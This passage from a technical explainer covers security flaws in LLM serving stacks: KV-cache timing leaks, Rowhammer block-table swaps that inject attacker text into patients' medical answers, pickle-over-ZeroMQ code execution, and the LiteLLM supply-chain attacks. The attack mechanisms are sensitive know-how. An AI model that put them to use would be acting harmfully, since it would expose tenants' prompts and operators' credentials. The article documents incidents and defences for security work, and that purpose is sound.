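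vLLM published an advisory about this in May 2025. According to OSV's *GHSA-4qjh-9fv9-r85r* (2025), an opening of eight tokens was enough to tell cached from uncached text almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. This means that in 99 per cent of random pairs, the cached request was the faster one.

How much an attacker can learn depends on what they already know. Addagada calculates that an unknown block of 16 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 152,000, has about 10⁸³ possible contents, far too many to try. But many business prompts come from a template in which only one field varies. If that field is an eight-digit account number, there are at most 10⁸ possibilities, and an attacker can check whether the cache contains a particular number with a single request. Larger blocks don't prevent this, because the attacker knows the rest of the block. The attacker would learn that somebody had recently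 asked about that account, but wouldn't see any of the conversation.

Published success rates are high, but they measure different things. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists three attacks, all research demonstrations by other researchers. One recovered users' input in 99 per cent of cases and another in 89 per cent, while the third succeeded in 43 to 100 per cent, depending on the area of law its targets asked about. Addagada points out that some of these attacks rebuild unknown text, while others choose from a list of candidates, which is much easier.

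### Separate caches and their cost

The simplest remedy is to give each tenant a different cache salt. In Addagada's version, the service computes the salt σ_p for tenant p from the tenant's identifier and a secret that customers don't know. The first key becomes

h₀ = H(σ_p ‖ tokens 0 to B − 1),

where ‖ means that the salt and the tokens are joined together. The rule for later blocks stays the same. Since every key includes the one before it, a different h₀ changes all of them, and Ben's prompt can no longer match Ana's blocks even if the two prompts are identical. vLLM offers this as the cache_salt field, although its version of the Anthropic Messages interface accepted the field only from 0.27.0.

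With separate caches, the engine has to process and store the same text once for every tenant. Chu and colleagues found that giving each user a separate cache instead of a shared one increased the time to the first token by 2.3 to 8.9 per cent for Llama-2-13B and by 8.3 to 38.9 per cent for the larger Llama-2-70B. The overhead depends on whether users repeat their own text or each other's, which varied widely among the three sets of prompts they analysed.

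| Set of prompts | Reuse between users | Reuse within one user |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Multitasks | 63% | 0% |
| ShareGPT V3 | 25% | 7% |
| Multiturn Chat | 9% | 31% |

Separate caches keep most of the benefit of caching in long conversations, because most of the repeated text comes from the same user. They lose nearly all of it when many users send one-off requests that begin with the same instructions.

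Several proposals try to recover some of this loss. SafeKV, a system by Chu and colleagues, treats every new block as private and shares it only after a series of filters find nothing sensitive in it. Compared with full separation, it reduced the added delay by up to 40.58 per cent and increased throughput by a factor of up to 2.66. Its protection depends on the filters, so it also watches for suspicious patterns of reuse and makes a block private again if it finds one.

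Addagada instead proposes adding the salt where prompts begin to differ. If the shared instructions fill blocks 0 to k − 1, those blocks keep their ordinary keys, and block k gets the key H(σ_p ‖ h_{k−1}, tokens of block k). All later keys then differ between tenants. For 2,000 shared tokens followed by 119 private ones, Addagada estimates that this method would give a delay of 41.2 milliseconds and keep about 93 per cent of the time saved by full sharing. With 1,500 shared tokens, the share kept drops to about 63 per cent. These estimates are calculated from measured delays, and Addagada tested the defence only in simulation. vLLM's salt always applies from the first block. Somebody also has to decide where the private part begins, and marking it too late would leave private text in the shared part.

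An operator can also keep one shared cache and disguise the fast answers, but Sun and Xiao show why this is hard. When the engine skips work for one request, it starts on the next one sooner, so every request behind it finishes earlier. On an otherwise idle GPU, a cached opening of 1,024 tokens brought forward all 16 requests behind it by 68 to 69 milliseconds. Delaying the answer to the cached request doesn't hide this, because an attacker can time their own requests further back in the queue.

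Sun and Xiao measure success as an "advantage", which is how often the attacker says "cached" when the text is cached minus how often they say it when it isn't, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect attacker scores 1. When the server handled recorded traffic from a real service at up to half its capacity, an attacker with a single attempt scored at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. Random delays of 20 milliseconds, which had stopped a simulated attack in Addagada's work, left the score above 0.98. Reducing the score to 0.1 on an idle engine required an average added delay of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per answer, far longer than the time the cache saves.

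They also prove that if an attacker's advantage can be at most ε, a tenant's gain from text written by k other accounts is at most of the order of kε. When ε is zero, tenants get no benefit from one another's text, and only the provider can keep the savings. The proof doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models, which send different tokens through different parts of the network, although the attack worked on one of these. The limit also applies to partial sharing, so an attacker can still detect whatever is shared. This may not matter for a standard set of instructions, since the attacker learns only that somebody is using the application.

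Giving each account its own salt closes the timing channel between accounts, but not between people who share an account. A reseller or an application may serve thousands of customers through one account with a model provider, and the provider can't tell them apart. Sun and Xiao therefore recommend a salt for each group that needs protection, supplied by the layer that can identify those groups. In the company assistant from the first section, that layer is the web server or the gateway. The engine identifies requests only by number, so it applies whatever salt it receives and shares the cache if it receives none.

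Salts also don't protect a semantic cache, which stores finished answers and returns them for questions with similar meanings. Such a cache has no exact key to salt, so the operator has to separate the stored answers by tenant.

### BlockJack and the block table

A salt affects only the search for reusable blocks. Once the engine has written a block's number into the block table, it uses that number without further checks. Wang and colleagues showed in November 2026 that changing one entry in that table is enough to connect two tenants' requests.

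They changed entries with Rowhammer, a technique that reads certain rows of a memory chip so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows. For example, one flipped bit can change an entry from block 5 to block 7, which may belong to another customer. If the altered entry belongs to the attacker, the attacker's answer can contain details of the victim's conversation. This worked on all seven models they tested. If the altered entry belongs to the victim, the victim's answer draws on text the attacker supplied. In 248 medical scenarios, between 5.2 and 41.1 per cent of the altered answers recommended less urgent care than the originals while still appearing to fit the patient's question.

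Wang and colleagues carried out both attacks on vLLM with real bit flips, and simulated the flips in software for two other engines, SGLang and Sonar. Rowhammer normally requires the attacker to run a program on the same physical machine, so a customer who can only send prompts has no obvious way to use it. The attacks are a greater concern for cloud services where strangers rent parts of one machine.

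vLLM's developers confirmed the vulnerability on 22 September, a week after Wang and colleagues reported it, and Sonar's maintainer reproduced it in November. Both projects proposed patches that check whether a block is actually assigned to the request that is about to use it. Wang and colleagues tested the patches and found them effective, at some cost in speed because the check runs during inference.

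To detect an altered block number, the engine needs to compare the table with a record of assignments kept separately, or the same fault could corrupt both. Checking only that the number is within the valid range would not be enough, because the altered number usually refers to a real block. The record must also allow several requests to use one block, since prefix caching depends on that. A check in the computer's main memory would miss a bit that flips on the GPU afterwards. vLLM's older design keeps the table in main memory and copies the active rows to the GPU before each pass through the model, while the newer one, the default for most models since version 0.25, keeps the table on the GPU.

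The same check should catch some ordinary software faults. In the race between two requests, for instance, the engine would detect that request A was about to read a block now assigned to request B. The check would not have caught CVE-2026-73558, where the block table was correct and the wrong data came from the batch itself.

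## How do flaws in serving libraries let outsiders in?

On 8 November 2026, an attacker broke into an inference server at NEAR AI, a company that sells access to AI models. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the attacker used a remote code execution flaw in SGLang, which let them run their own code on the server over a network. The attacker could then have read requests the server was processing that day.

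Code execution can expose far more data than the mix-ups in redis-py and vLLM. An inference engine keeps all its tenants' prompts, unfinished answers and cached text in memory, where any code running inside the engine can read them. That code can also replace the functions that keep tenants apart, which is how Shi and colleagues got vLLM to send Bob a reply meant for Alice.

The requests at risk included some in NEAR AI's confidential mode, which uses a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the hardware that hides its contents even from the company operating the machine. SGLang ran inside that environment, so the attacker's code also ran there.

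From that server the attacker reached other internal systems, downloaded account details for about 100 users and took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents. NEAR AI fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported it to the SGLang project. But two days after the break-in, The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) noted that the company had not given a CVE number or the affected versions, so it is unclear whether the attacker used one of the published SGLang flaws described below.

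### What pickle does when it loads data

Many of the published flaws involve pickle, Python's built-in format for turning objects into bytes. An inference engine's processes use it to send each other work. Because a Python object can be almost anything, pickle stores instructions for rebuilding it, and these can include a function to call and its arguments.

The receiving program rebuilds the object with pickle.loads, which carries out the instructions. Normally the named function creates the object. But Orca Security, a cloud security company, explains that pickle accepts any function, including one that runs a command on the machine. Checking the object afterwards is too late, because the command has already run.

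Loading pickle data is fairly safe when only trusted programs can send it. It becomes dangerous when a serving engine reads the data from a network socket, an address and port where a program accepts messages. Many engines do this with pyzmq, the Python version of a messaging library called ZeroMQ. Its recv_pyobj function receives a message and passes it straight to pickle.loads. If the socket is open to other machines and the engine doesn't check who is sending, an attacker can take over the engine with one message.

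Oligo Security's *CVE-2024-50050* quotes pyzmq's maintainer, who agreed that recv_pyobj is only for trusted senders but said using it on an open socket was the application's choice. pyzmq has since added a clear warning to its documentation. Formats such as JSON and msgpack avoid the problem because they describe only data.

### ShadowMQ: one flaw in six projects

The security company Oligo first noticed this combination in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications with its Llama models. Oligo later found it in five more projects and named the pattern ShadowMQ.

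| Project | CVE | Dates | Fix | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | CVE-2024-50050 | Reported 29 September 2024, fixed 10 October | JSON, in version 0.0.41 | Network access to the socket |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | CVE-2025-23254 | Published 1 May 2025 | Message authentication, in version 0.18.2 | Local access to the server |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Published 6 May 2025 | None for the old engine; the new one is unaffected | Control of the main machine or its traffic |
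| Max Server (Modular) | CVE-2025-60455 | Fixed June 2025, published 18 November | msgpack | An experimental feature switched on |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | None | Unpatched in November 2025 | None | Not specified |
| SGLang | None before 2026 | Incomplete fixes by November 2025 | See below | Network access to the socket |

Oligo gives an exact report date only for Llama Stack. In November 2025, it attributed the flaw's spread to copied code. The evidence for copying starts with vLLM. SGLang's vulnerable file begins with "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. The Hacker News described the Llama Stack flaw as the root cause, but Oligo gives no example of a file that another project copied from Llama Stack.

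Copying code makes a flaw harder to remove because fixing the original doesn't fix the copies. An advisory for vLLM also lists only vLLM, so SGLang's operators would have had no notice that they were running the same flawed code.

Sources cite different CVEs for vLLM. Orca cites CVE-2024-9053 as its example of unsafe pickle use in the library, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-47277* (2025) describes a similar flaw in PyNcclPipe, a component that transfers cached data between machines. The ShadowMQ flaw is CVE-2025-30165. NVD's *CVE-2025-30165 Detail* describes pickle data arriving over ZeroMQ, and MITRE's official record links that CVE to vLLM's advisory.

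Oligo lists the vLLM flaw as fixed, but vLLM's maintainers decided not to repair the affected code. The code was part of an older engine, off by default since version 0.8.0, and they considered a fix too invasive. A copy of vLLM's advisory (2025) now lists 0.10.0 as the patched version.

The vLLM flaw was also harder to reach than the general description of ShadowMQ suggests. It affected only models split across several machines, where the secondary machines connect to a main one and unpickle what it sends. An attacker first had to control the main machine or redirect its traffic, so an outsider could not exploit the flaw just by connecting over the internet. But an attacker who had compromised the main machine could use the flaw to compromise the secondary ones.

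CISA recorded no exploitation of any of the four CVEs in the table (MITRE; OpenCVE, 2025; GCVE records for Llama Stack and Max Server), but it assessed each one within two days of publication.

### SGLang's unfinished repairs

On 4 February 2026, Igor Stepansky of Orca reported two more flaws in optional parts of the SGLang engine, now CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060. The first is in its server for generating images and video, which automatically opens a ZeroMQ socket on the port one above the web server's. That socket accepted connections on every network interface because the code ignored SGLang's setting for restricting it.

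Orca rated both flaws 9.8 out of 10 but noted that they did not affect ordinary text-only servers. It had not seen either flaw exploited. It also counted more than 20 uses of pickle.loads and similar functions across SGLang's code, so fixing two would leave most of the problem in place.

SGLang's maintainers didn't respond to the reports, so CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, wrote a patch. The patch made the socket accept only local connections by default and switched messages to msgpack, but for compatibility it still used pickle for any message that msgpack couldn't read. A malicious pickle message would still have reached pickle.loads, so only the restriction to local connections would have stopped an outsider. SGLang fixed the flaws in version 0.5.10, according to CERT/CC.

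More reports followed:

- In May, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) described another exposed socket, CVE-2026-7301, and a flaw in a public endpoint, CVE-2026-7304.
- On 16 July, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) added CVE-2026-14890, an exposed socket in an optional backup system.
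- On 30 July, CERT/CC listed six more flaws. In one of them, CVE-2026-15969, an attacker could get past SGLang's filter for pickle data because its list of forbidden functions was incomplete.

None of these flaws had a patch when CERT/CC published its notices, which report no attacks. The maintainers had started to replace pickle with msgpack, but pickle was still the default in late July.

The pattern also appeared in LMCache, a program that stores and shares KV caches for engines such as vLLM. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that the security company JFrog disclosed CVE-2026-105192 on 7 October, before any fixed version existed. An attacker who could reach LMCache's standalone server over the network could run code on it without logging in. In the project's official container images, that code would run as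 root, the account with full privileges. JFrog's disclosure included no way for operators to check whether someone had already attacked their server.

### Should an internal socket need protection?

Severity ratings for these flaws vary widely. Meta rated the Llama Stack flaw 6.3, while the security company Snyk gave it 9.3. Part of the disagreement is over whether an attacker should ever be able to reach such a socket.

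vLLM and PyTorch both hold the operator responsible for isolating this traffic, and PyTorch leaves out authorisation for the sake of speed. CERT/CC and JFrog also recommend restricting network access, and this does stop an outsider who has no other way in.

Some projects made this advice hard to follow, which weakens the argument. Antiproof, which reported the May flaws, found that all the serving examples in SGLang's installation guide set the server to listen on every network interface. LMCache listens only on the local machine by default, but its Kubernetes example opens the server to every interface. In vLLM's PyNcclPipe flaw, PyTorch listened on every interface even when operators specified a private address. According to OSV, PyTorch considered this intentional, so vLLM added a workaround. Until then, even operators who had set the address correctly needed a firewall.

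CVE-2026-7304 is in the SGLang endpoint that receives ordinary prompts, rather than in an internal socket. If the operator has enabled custom logit processors, which are small functions that adjust the model's choice of words, a request can include one in a format similar to pickle. Any client who can send prompts can then run code on the server. The option is off by default, but SGLang's documentation recommends it for DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.

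Oligo's evidence of exposure is less precise than its severity claims. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets on the public internet by searching for the bytes that open every ZeroMQ connection. Those bytes don't indicate whether the program behind a socket uses pickle or is an inference engine. Oligo said only that some clearly belonged to production inference servers.

A score of 9.8 is reasonable for a server whose socket an attacker can reach, but it does not measure how many servers are exposed this way. Operators should isolate these sockets, as the maintainers say, but that is a poor reason to keep pickle, because isolation offers no protection once an attacker controls a machine inside the network. At NEAR AI, the attacker moved from one server to other systems. Message authentication or a data-only format would still protect the other machines in such a case, at least if the attacker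 had not also obtained the keys.

### A malformed image sent to vLLM

An attacker could exploit CVE-2026-22778 by sending vLLM an image, and isolating internal sockets does not prevent this. A service that accepts images has to decode whatever its customers upload, and vLLM relies on other libraries to do so.

NVD describes an attack that combines two faults. When vLLM received an invalid image, the Python image library PIL reported an error that contained an address in the server's memory, and vLLM returned that error to the client. Operating systems place programs at random addresses so that attackers can't predict them, but the leaked address reduced the possibilities from four billion to about eight.

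The second fault was in the JPEG2000 image decoder in OpenCV and FFmpeg, two widely used media libraries. A crafted image could make the decoder write beyond the memory reserved for it. An attacker who had the leaked address could use this flaw to run code on the server.

The flaw affected vLLM from version 0.8.3 until 0.14.1, which fixed it. An attacker needed access to an endpoint that accepts images. NVD's description mentions no attacks. The decoder fault was outside vLLM's own code, so an operator who reviewed only vLLM would have missed that half of the problem.

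### Provider keys in the LiteLLM gateway

Attackers exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, a gateway that looks up each request's virtual key in a database. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, LiteLLM inserted the caller's key directly into the text of a database query. A caller could therefore send a "key" containing database commands, and the database would run them. This is called SQL injection, and the usual defence is to pass the value separately from the query.

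The flaw was in the key check, so the attacker didn't need a valid key, only access to the gateway's ordinary model endpoints. The flaw affected versions from 1.81.16 until the fix in 1.83.7.

Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, reported that the security company Sysdig saw targeted attacks within days of the flaw's disclosure. VPN Central's *Critical LiteLLM SQL injection flaw is already being exploited in the wild* reports that the attacker targeted three database tables, which can hold virtual keys, credentials for model providers and configuration settings. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 8 May 2026.

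A break-in at the gateway is especially damaging because the gateway holds the company's keys for model providers. A thief who copies them can call each provider directly, at the company's expense and outside the gateway's budgets and logs. Installing version 1.83.7 fixes the vulnerability, but the stolen keys keep working until someone revokes them at each provider. Stolen virtual keys create a separate risk inside the company, because anyone who has a team's key can send requests in that team's name.

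Keys can also leak from the database without an attacker. In March 2026, LiteLLM disclosed that some custom guardrails (filters that check requests) caused the gateway to log complete request headers. These could include API keys in plain text, which administrators and anyone with access to the monitoring system could see.

A second way past LiteLLM's login check began with CVE-2026-48710, also called BadHost, a flaw in Starlette. Both LiteLLM and vLLM depend on this web library. LiteLLM's notice links to that CVE, but GitLab's *CVE-2026-49468* (2026) lists LiteLLM's own flaw separately.

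Every web request has a Host header that names the site the client wants. Starlette used this header to rebuild the full web address, and LiteLLM used the path in that address to decide whether the request needed a login. FastAPI, another part of the software, used the path actually requested to choose which function to run. An attacker could craft a Host header that made the two paths differ, so that LiteLLM checked the rules for one page while FastAPI opened another, possibly a protected management page.

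To exploit the flaw, an attacker had to get a request with an arbitrary Host header through to the gateway. GitLab considers most LiteLLM installations safe because many services sit behind a proxy or content delivery network that rejects or corrects such headers. LiteLLM fixed its part of the flaw in version 1.84.0 and said none of its cloud customers were affected. Neither GitLab's notice nor LiteLLM's reports an attack.

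SecWest's *BadHost* argues that Starlette's rating of 6.5 seriously understates the effect on programs built on it. Both assessments can be right, because the harm depends on whether a program uses the reconstructed address for security decisions, and Starlette's developers can't know which programs do. According to Tenable, Starlette 1.0.1 fixes the underlying fault by checking the header before using it.

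### Out of the container and onto the host

Some cloud services rent GPU time to customers who run their own software in containers, and several customers may share a machine. To connect the containers to the GPUs, NVIDIA's Container Toolkit runs some code with full privileges on the host machine.

In 2025, the cloud security company Wiz disclosed CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in how the toolkit handles hooks, which are programs that run at set points in a container's life, such as its start. The Hacker News (2025) describes how a customer could put a malicious library in a container image and get the toolkit's privileged process to load it. The image needed only three lines of instructions. The library would then run as root on the host, outside the container.

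From there, SecurityWeek explains, the attacker could steal or alter the data and models of every other customer on the same hardware. Separation inside an inference engine doesn't prevent this, because root on the host can normally read the memory of any ordinary container.

The attacker had to be able to run their own container image on the machine, which a customer who only sends prompts to a hosted model can't do. The sources describe Wiz's demonstration but no real attacks. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-29902* (2025) lists toolkit versions up to 1.17.7 as affected and 1.17.8 as fixed, with a severity of 9.0.

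SC Media reports that Wiz, using data from more than 100,000 public cloud environments, estimated that about 37 per cent could be vulnerable. The figure measures how common the toolkit was, and it includes companies that run only their own containers, where an attacker would first have to get a malicious image into the company's systems. Cloud services that accept images from strangers faced the greatest risk, but the estimate doesn't show how many there were.

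## What happens when an official library release is itself malicious?

Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM twice in 2026, on 24 March and 21 October. Both times, operators who installed the newest version from the usual place received code that copied their passwords and keys. In March the attackers used a stolen token to upload two versions directly to PyPI. In October they made LiteLLM's own release system build, sign and publish a third.

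| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| First way in | A malicious release of the scanner Trivy | An exposed key to an internal tool |
| Credentials used to publish | A PyPI token | Several stolen GitHub tokens |
| Route to users | Direct upload to PyPI | LiteLLM's release pipeline |
| Official Docker image | Safe | Malicious under four tags |
| Time on PyPI | 2 h 32 min | 1 h 44 min |
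| Downloads | Over 119,000 | About 49,000 |

### March: a scanner that could read the publishing token

Trivy is an open-source vulnerability scanner that the LiteLLM project ran automatically on its code. On 19 March a group known as TeamPCP used one of the Trivy project's automated accounts to publish a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. According to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, the group also changed 75 of the 76 version tags of trivy-action, the component that runs Trivy in GitHub's build system. A tag is a movable name for one state of the code, so projects that requested an old version by its tag could receive malicious code instead.

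*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), describes three weaknesses in the company's build pipeline, the automated system that tests and publishes its code. All the steps shared one environment on CircleCI, a hosted build service. Any step could read the long-lived credentials stored there for publishing to PyPI and the Docker registries. The pipeline also had not pinned Trivy, a vulnerability scanner, to a fixed version. The malicious version of Trivy therefore ran with access to a publishing token it did not need.

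Five days later, the attackers used the token to upload their packages straight to PyPI, bypassing the pipeline. LiteLLM's public source code therefore never contained the malware, and an operator who read every change on GitHub before upgrading would not have found it.

### October: a key that nobody revoked

The October attack began with a mistake on 27 May. Jensen and Wang (2026) report in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that a configuration file in a public LiteLLM repository contained the master key to the company's Agent Platform, an experimental tool for running coding agents. Staff noticed quickly, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but they never revoked the master key.

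The platform needed access to GitHub so that its agents could propose code changes. LiteLLM had given it an unrestricted token belonging to the owner of the GitHub organisation. On 10 October, four and a half months after the exposure, an attacker used the master key to enter the platform and took this token, which gave them control of every repository. The token also let them bypass two-factor checks, because GitHub issues such tokens after the user has already passed those checks.

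Over the next 11 days, the attacker ran build jobs that extracted more secrets, including two engineers' tokens. The attacker then tried to make the release repository fetch LiteLLM's code from a malicious copy. They couldn't get the change approved, so they used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and made the change anyway.

A release normally needed one engineer to start it and a special account, tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, to approve it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

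LiteLLM's early updates about the attack contained errors. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean summary written during the investigation, repeats the company's initial belief that the GitHub token came from the logs of an exposed LiteLLM server. Jensen and Wang's account, published later on 23 October, replaces that explanation.

### Code that runs whenever Python starts

Malicious code in a library normally runs when a program imports the library. That was true of LiteLLM version 1.82.7, in which the attackers had altered the gateway's main file, proxy_server.py. Version 1.82.8 contained the same code and added a file called litellm_init.pth. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that this file runs whenever Python starts, even if the program doesn't use LiteLLM.

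When Python starts, it looks for files ending in .pth in site-packages, the folder where pip installs libraries. These files usually list other folders that contain code, but Python executes any line in them that begins with "import". Python also runs a module called sitecustomize, if one exists, which administrators can use for local settings.

LiteLLM 1.107.0 used both methods. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found three added files. The first, cook.pth, is 12 bytes long and contains only "import cook", which loads the second, cook.py, to steal credentials. The third, sitecustomize.py, starts a background program. Every hour, this program looks up a server address in a file on GitHub, runs the stealer again, and downloads and runs further code from that server. An operator who changed all the passwords but left this program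 running could have the new ones stolen within an hour.

The Korean summary advises deleting the malicious files before using pip to install a safe version. Pip is itself a Python program, so starting it would run the stealer again.

A startup file also affects other parts of the serving stack that share its Python environment. For example, if an operator installs LiteLLM alongside vLLM, starting vLLM runs the malicious code with access to whatever vLLM can read. Separate environments limit this because each has its own site-packages folder.

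This mechanism exposed the March malware. Its startup file launched a second Python process, which ran the same file and launched a third, and so on. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how a user named McMahon found the malware after his computer ran out of memory. The repeated launches were unintentional, and the malware might have stayed on PyPI for longer if the attackers had added a small check to prevent them.

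### What the code stole

Both attacks collected the credentials a server uses to reach other systems. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists environment variables, SSH keys for logging in to other machines, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords. The March malware encrypted this data and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, an address that looked official but did not belong to LiteLLM.

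*LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the October version also took saved browser passwords, tokens for AI development tools and the model providers' keys in the gateway's own database. On cloud machines, the malware also requested the machine's temporary credentials from the cloud provider's internal metadata service.

These thefts put tenants' data at risk even though the malware did not target prompts or conversations. Anyone with the password to a shared database can read every tenant's records if the database accepts their connection. The service's checks don't apply because the attacker never sends the service a request.

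The October attacker seems to have wanted free use of AI models. Wiz found that the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload to see which AI models each account could use, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Wiz said this matched a known pattern in which criminals run models on stolen accounts at the owners' expense. The attacker behaved similarly inside LiteLLM's own systems, focusing on keys for model providers. By 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

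The damage from March is also uncertain. Ofonagoro (2026) reported in August, in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, that the malicious releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of build pipelines. The pipelines outnumber the downloads PyPI counted, so they can't all have fetched the package directly from PyPI.

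Australian police have charged two men they believe to be members of TeamPCP. Martin describes the October attacker as unidentified.

### Forty minutes or two and a half hours?

LiteLLM says that the March packages were live for "about 40 minutes" before PyPI quarantined them. PyPI's *Incident Report* gives much longer times:

- from upload to the first report, 1 hour 19 minutes
- from the first report to quarantine, 1 hour 12 minutes
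- from upload to quarantine, 2 hours 32 minutes.

PyPI's figures are more credible. The registry controls the uploads and the quarantine, and it published its report after LiteLLM's first statements. If the first report arrived after 79 minutes, a quarantine at 40 minutes makes little sense. The download count also fits the longer period. PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, which would be almost 3,000 a minute over 40 minutes, compared with LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 a minute for all versions together.

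LiteLLM also tells users to check anything they installed between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC. This window is safe to use because it runs past the actual exposure, to the time when LiteLLM and PyPI had finished deleting the packages. A script on the same page searches an organisation's build logs for the malicious versions, but its preset window closes at 12:44 UTC. Counting 2 hours 32 minutes from 10:39, the quarantine began at about 13:11, so the script could miss installations in the last 27 minutes before the quarantine.

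PyPI used the download count to estimate how many installations fetch whatever version is newest:

119,000 downloads ÷ 152 minutes ≈ 783 a minute

783 ÷ 1,700 ≈ 46 per cent

LiteLLM's weekly total varies between 15 and 20 million installations, so PyPI gives a range of about 40 to 50 per cent. The estimate is rough because the 1,700 is an average over the whole week, including nights and weekends, while the attack took place on a Tuesday. If installations were running faster than average that day, the unpinned share was lower. The figure also counts installations, not organisations, and one automated build system can install the same package hundreds of times a day.

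In October, LiteLLM's staff learned of the malicious release shortly before 13:00 UTC, about 80 minutes after it appeared, which was almost the same delay as in March. The removal was faster, and PyPI had frozen the release by 13:23. But the Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to the registry.

Martin cites Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads for October, or roughly 470 a minute. This is well below the March rate, but the two counts come from different organisations and LiteLLM's normal download rate may have changed, so the difference doesn't show that more users had pinned their versions.

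### Pinned versions and lock files

Operators who had pinned LiteLLM to an earlier version were safe in both attacks, as long as they didn't upgrade while the malicious release was available. In March this included everyone who used LiteLLM's official Docker image, because its build instructions named exact versions. People who built their own image during the attack with "pip install litellm", without specifying a version, were exposed. So were some people who had never chosen LiteLLM, because an agent framework or another tool installed it as an unpinned transitive dependency.

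In October, LiteLLM's release pipeline published malicious official images under the tags v1.107.0, latest, main-latest and main-stable. The last three tags are meant to move to newer images over time, so an operator who downloaded main-stable again the day the malicious images were published could receive the malware. Customers who used LiteLLM's private enterprise registry were unaffected.

PyPI recommends lock files for applications. A lock file lists the exact version of every package, including transitive dependencies, and a hash of each file. The installer stops if a downloaded file doesn't match its hash. PyPI warns that the output of "pip freeze", which many developers save for this purpose, is not a lock file because it contains no hashes.

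In the Trivy attack, the attackers moved existing tags to malicious code, so a project that had pinned trivy-action to a tag could still receive the malware. Pinning to a Git commit hash prevented this, because different code has a different hash. PyPI also advises maintainers to pin the tools in their build pipelines by hash.

A lock file protects an operator only until the next update. Somebody who updated their lock file at noon UTC on 21 October would have recorded version 1.107.0 with a correct hash, and the installer would then have accepted the malicious file. Pinning needs to be combined with a way to decide when a new release is safe to adopt, such as a cooldown. A cooldown would have avoided both attacks because PyPI removed the packages within hours.

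### What signatures and trusted publishing prove

After March, LiteLLM adopted two further defences. The first, trusted publishing, replaces the stored PyPI token. A project's maintainers specify on PyPI which automated build job may publish its releases. When that job runs, the build service confirms the job's identity and PyPI issues a short-lived credential, so a malicious scanner would have no long-lived PyPI token to steal.

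Trusted publishing can also produce an attestation, a signed record of the build job that published a file. Attestations let users notice when a release did not come through the project's normal process. If LiteLLM had used them before March, the two malicious versions would have stood out because the attackers uploaded them by hand.

The second defence was to sign Docker images with a tool called cosign. A valid signature proves that an image hasn't changed since somebody with the right key signed it. Dholakia and Jaff hoped this would keep users safe even if attackers stole the credentials for PyPI or the Docker registry and used them to publish malicious releases.

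The October attack passed both kinds of check because LiteLLM's real pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version. The signature correctly identified who had made the package, but it was not evidence that the code was safe or matched the public source.

LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October. Since 15 November it has used "keyless" signing, in which the signature identifies a build job and there is no stored key to steal. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the instructions for a 4 December version, in which users check that the signature identifies the job release.yml in the project-releaser repository. This check would stop a thief who had copied the old key, but it probably would not have stopped the October attacker, who changed where the release repository got its code and then let the repository publish normally.

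Comparing the package with the public source did reveal the attack. Singh found an extra line in a build file that told the build tool to include a folder named "cook". No public version of LiteLLM's code contained that line or the folder. LiteLLM had used the same kind of comparison after March to verify its older releases.

This check is hard to automate, though, because LiteLLM's genuine releases didn't match their source exactly either. The build process made small, harmless edits to four other files, as it had in the previous release. The tag for version 1.107.0 also pointed to code labelled 1.108.0. A tool that flagged every difference would have raised alarms about safe releases too, and users might have learned to ignore it.

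### Why the hardening after March did not prevent October

After the first attack, LiteLLM stopped releases for a week while it rebuilt its pipeline and investigated with two security firms, Mandiant and Veria Labs, according to its *v1.83.0*. It replaced the affected credentials, deleted about 6,000 old code branches and began running security scans in a separate environment. It also moved the release process to its own repository, so that a compromised test would be further from the publishing credentials.

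These measures addressed the March attack fairly well. In October the attacker got around them with the owner's token and the two engineers' tokens.

| Control | What it could stop | What happened in October |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted publishing | Theft of a stored PyPI token | The attacker used the approved build job |
| Separate release repository | A compromised test reaching the release system | The owner's token gave access to both |
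| Required approval for changes | One person altering the release process | The owner's token switched the rule off |
| Approval from an office device | A release by someone outside the office | LiteLLM had relaxed the rule that week |
| Signed images | Images made outside the pipeline | The pipeline signed the malicious image |
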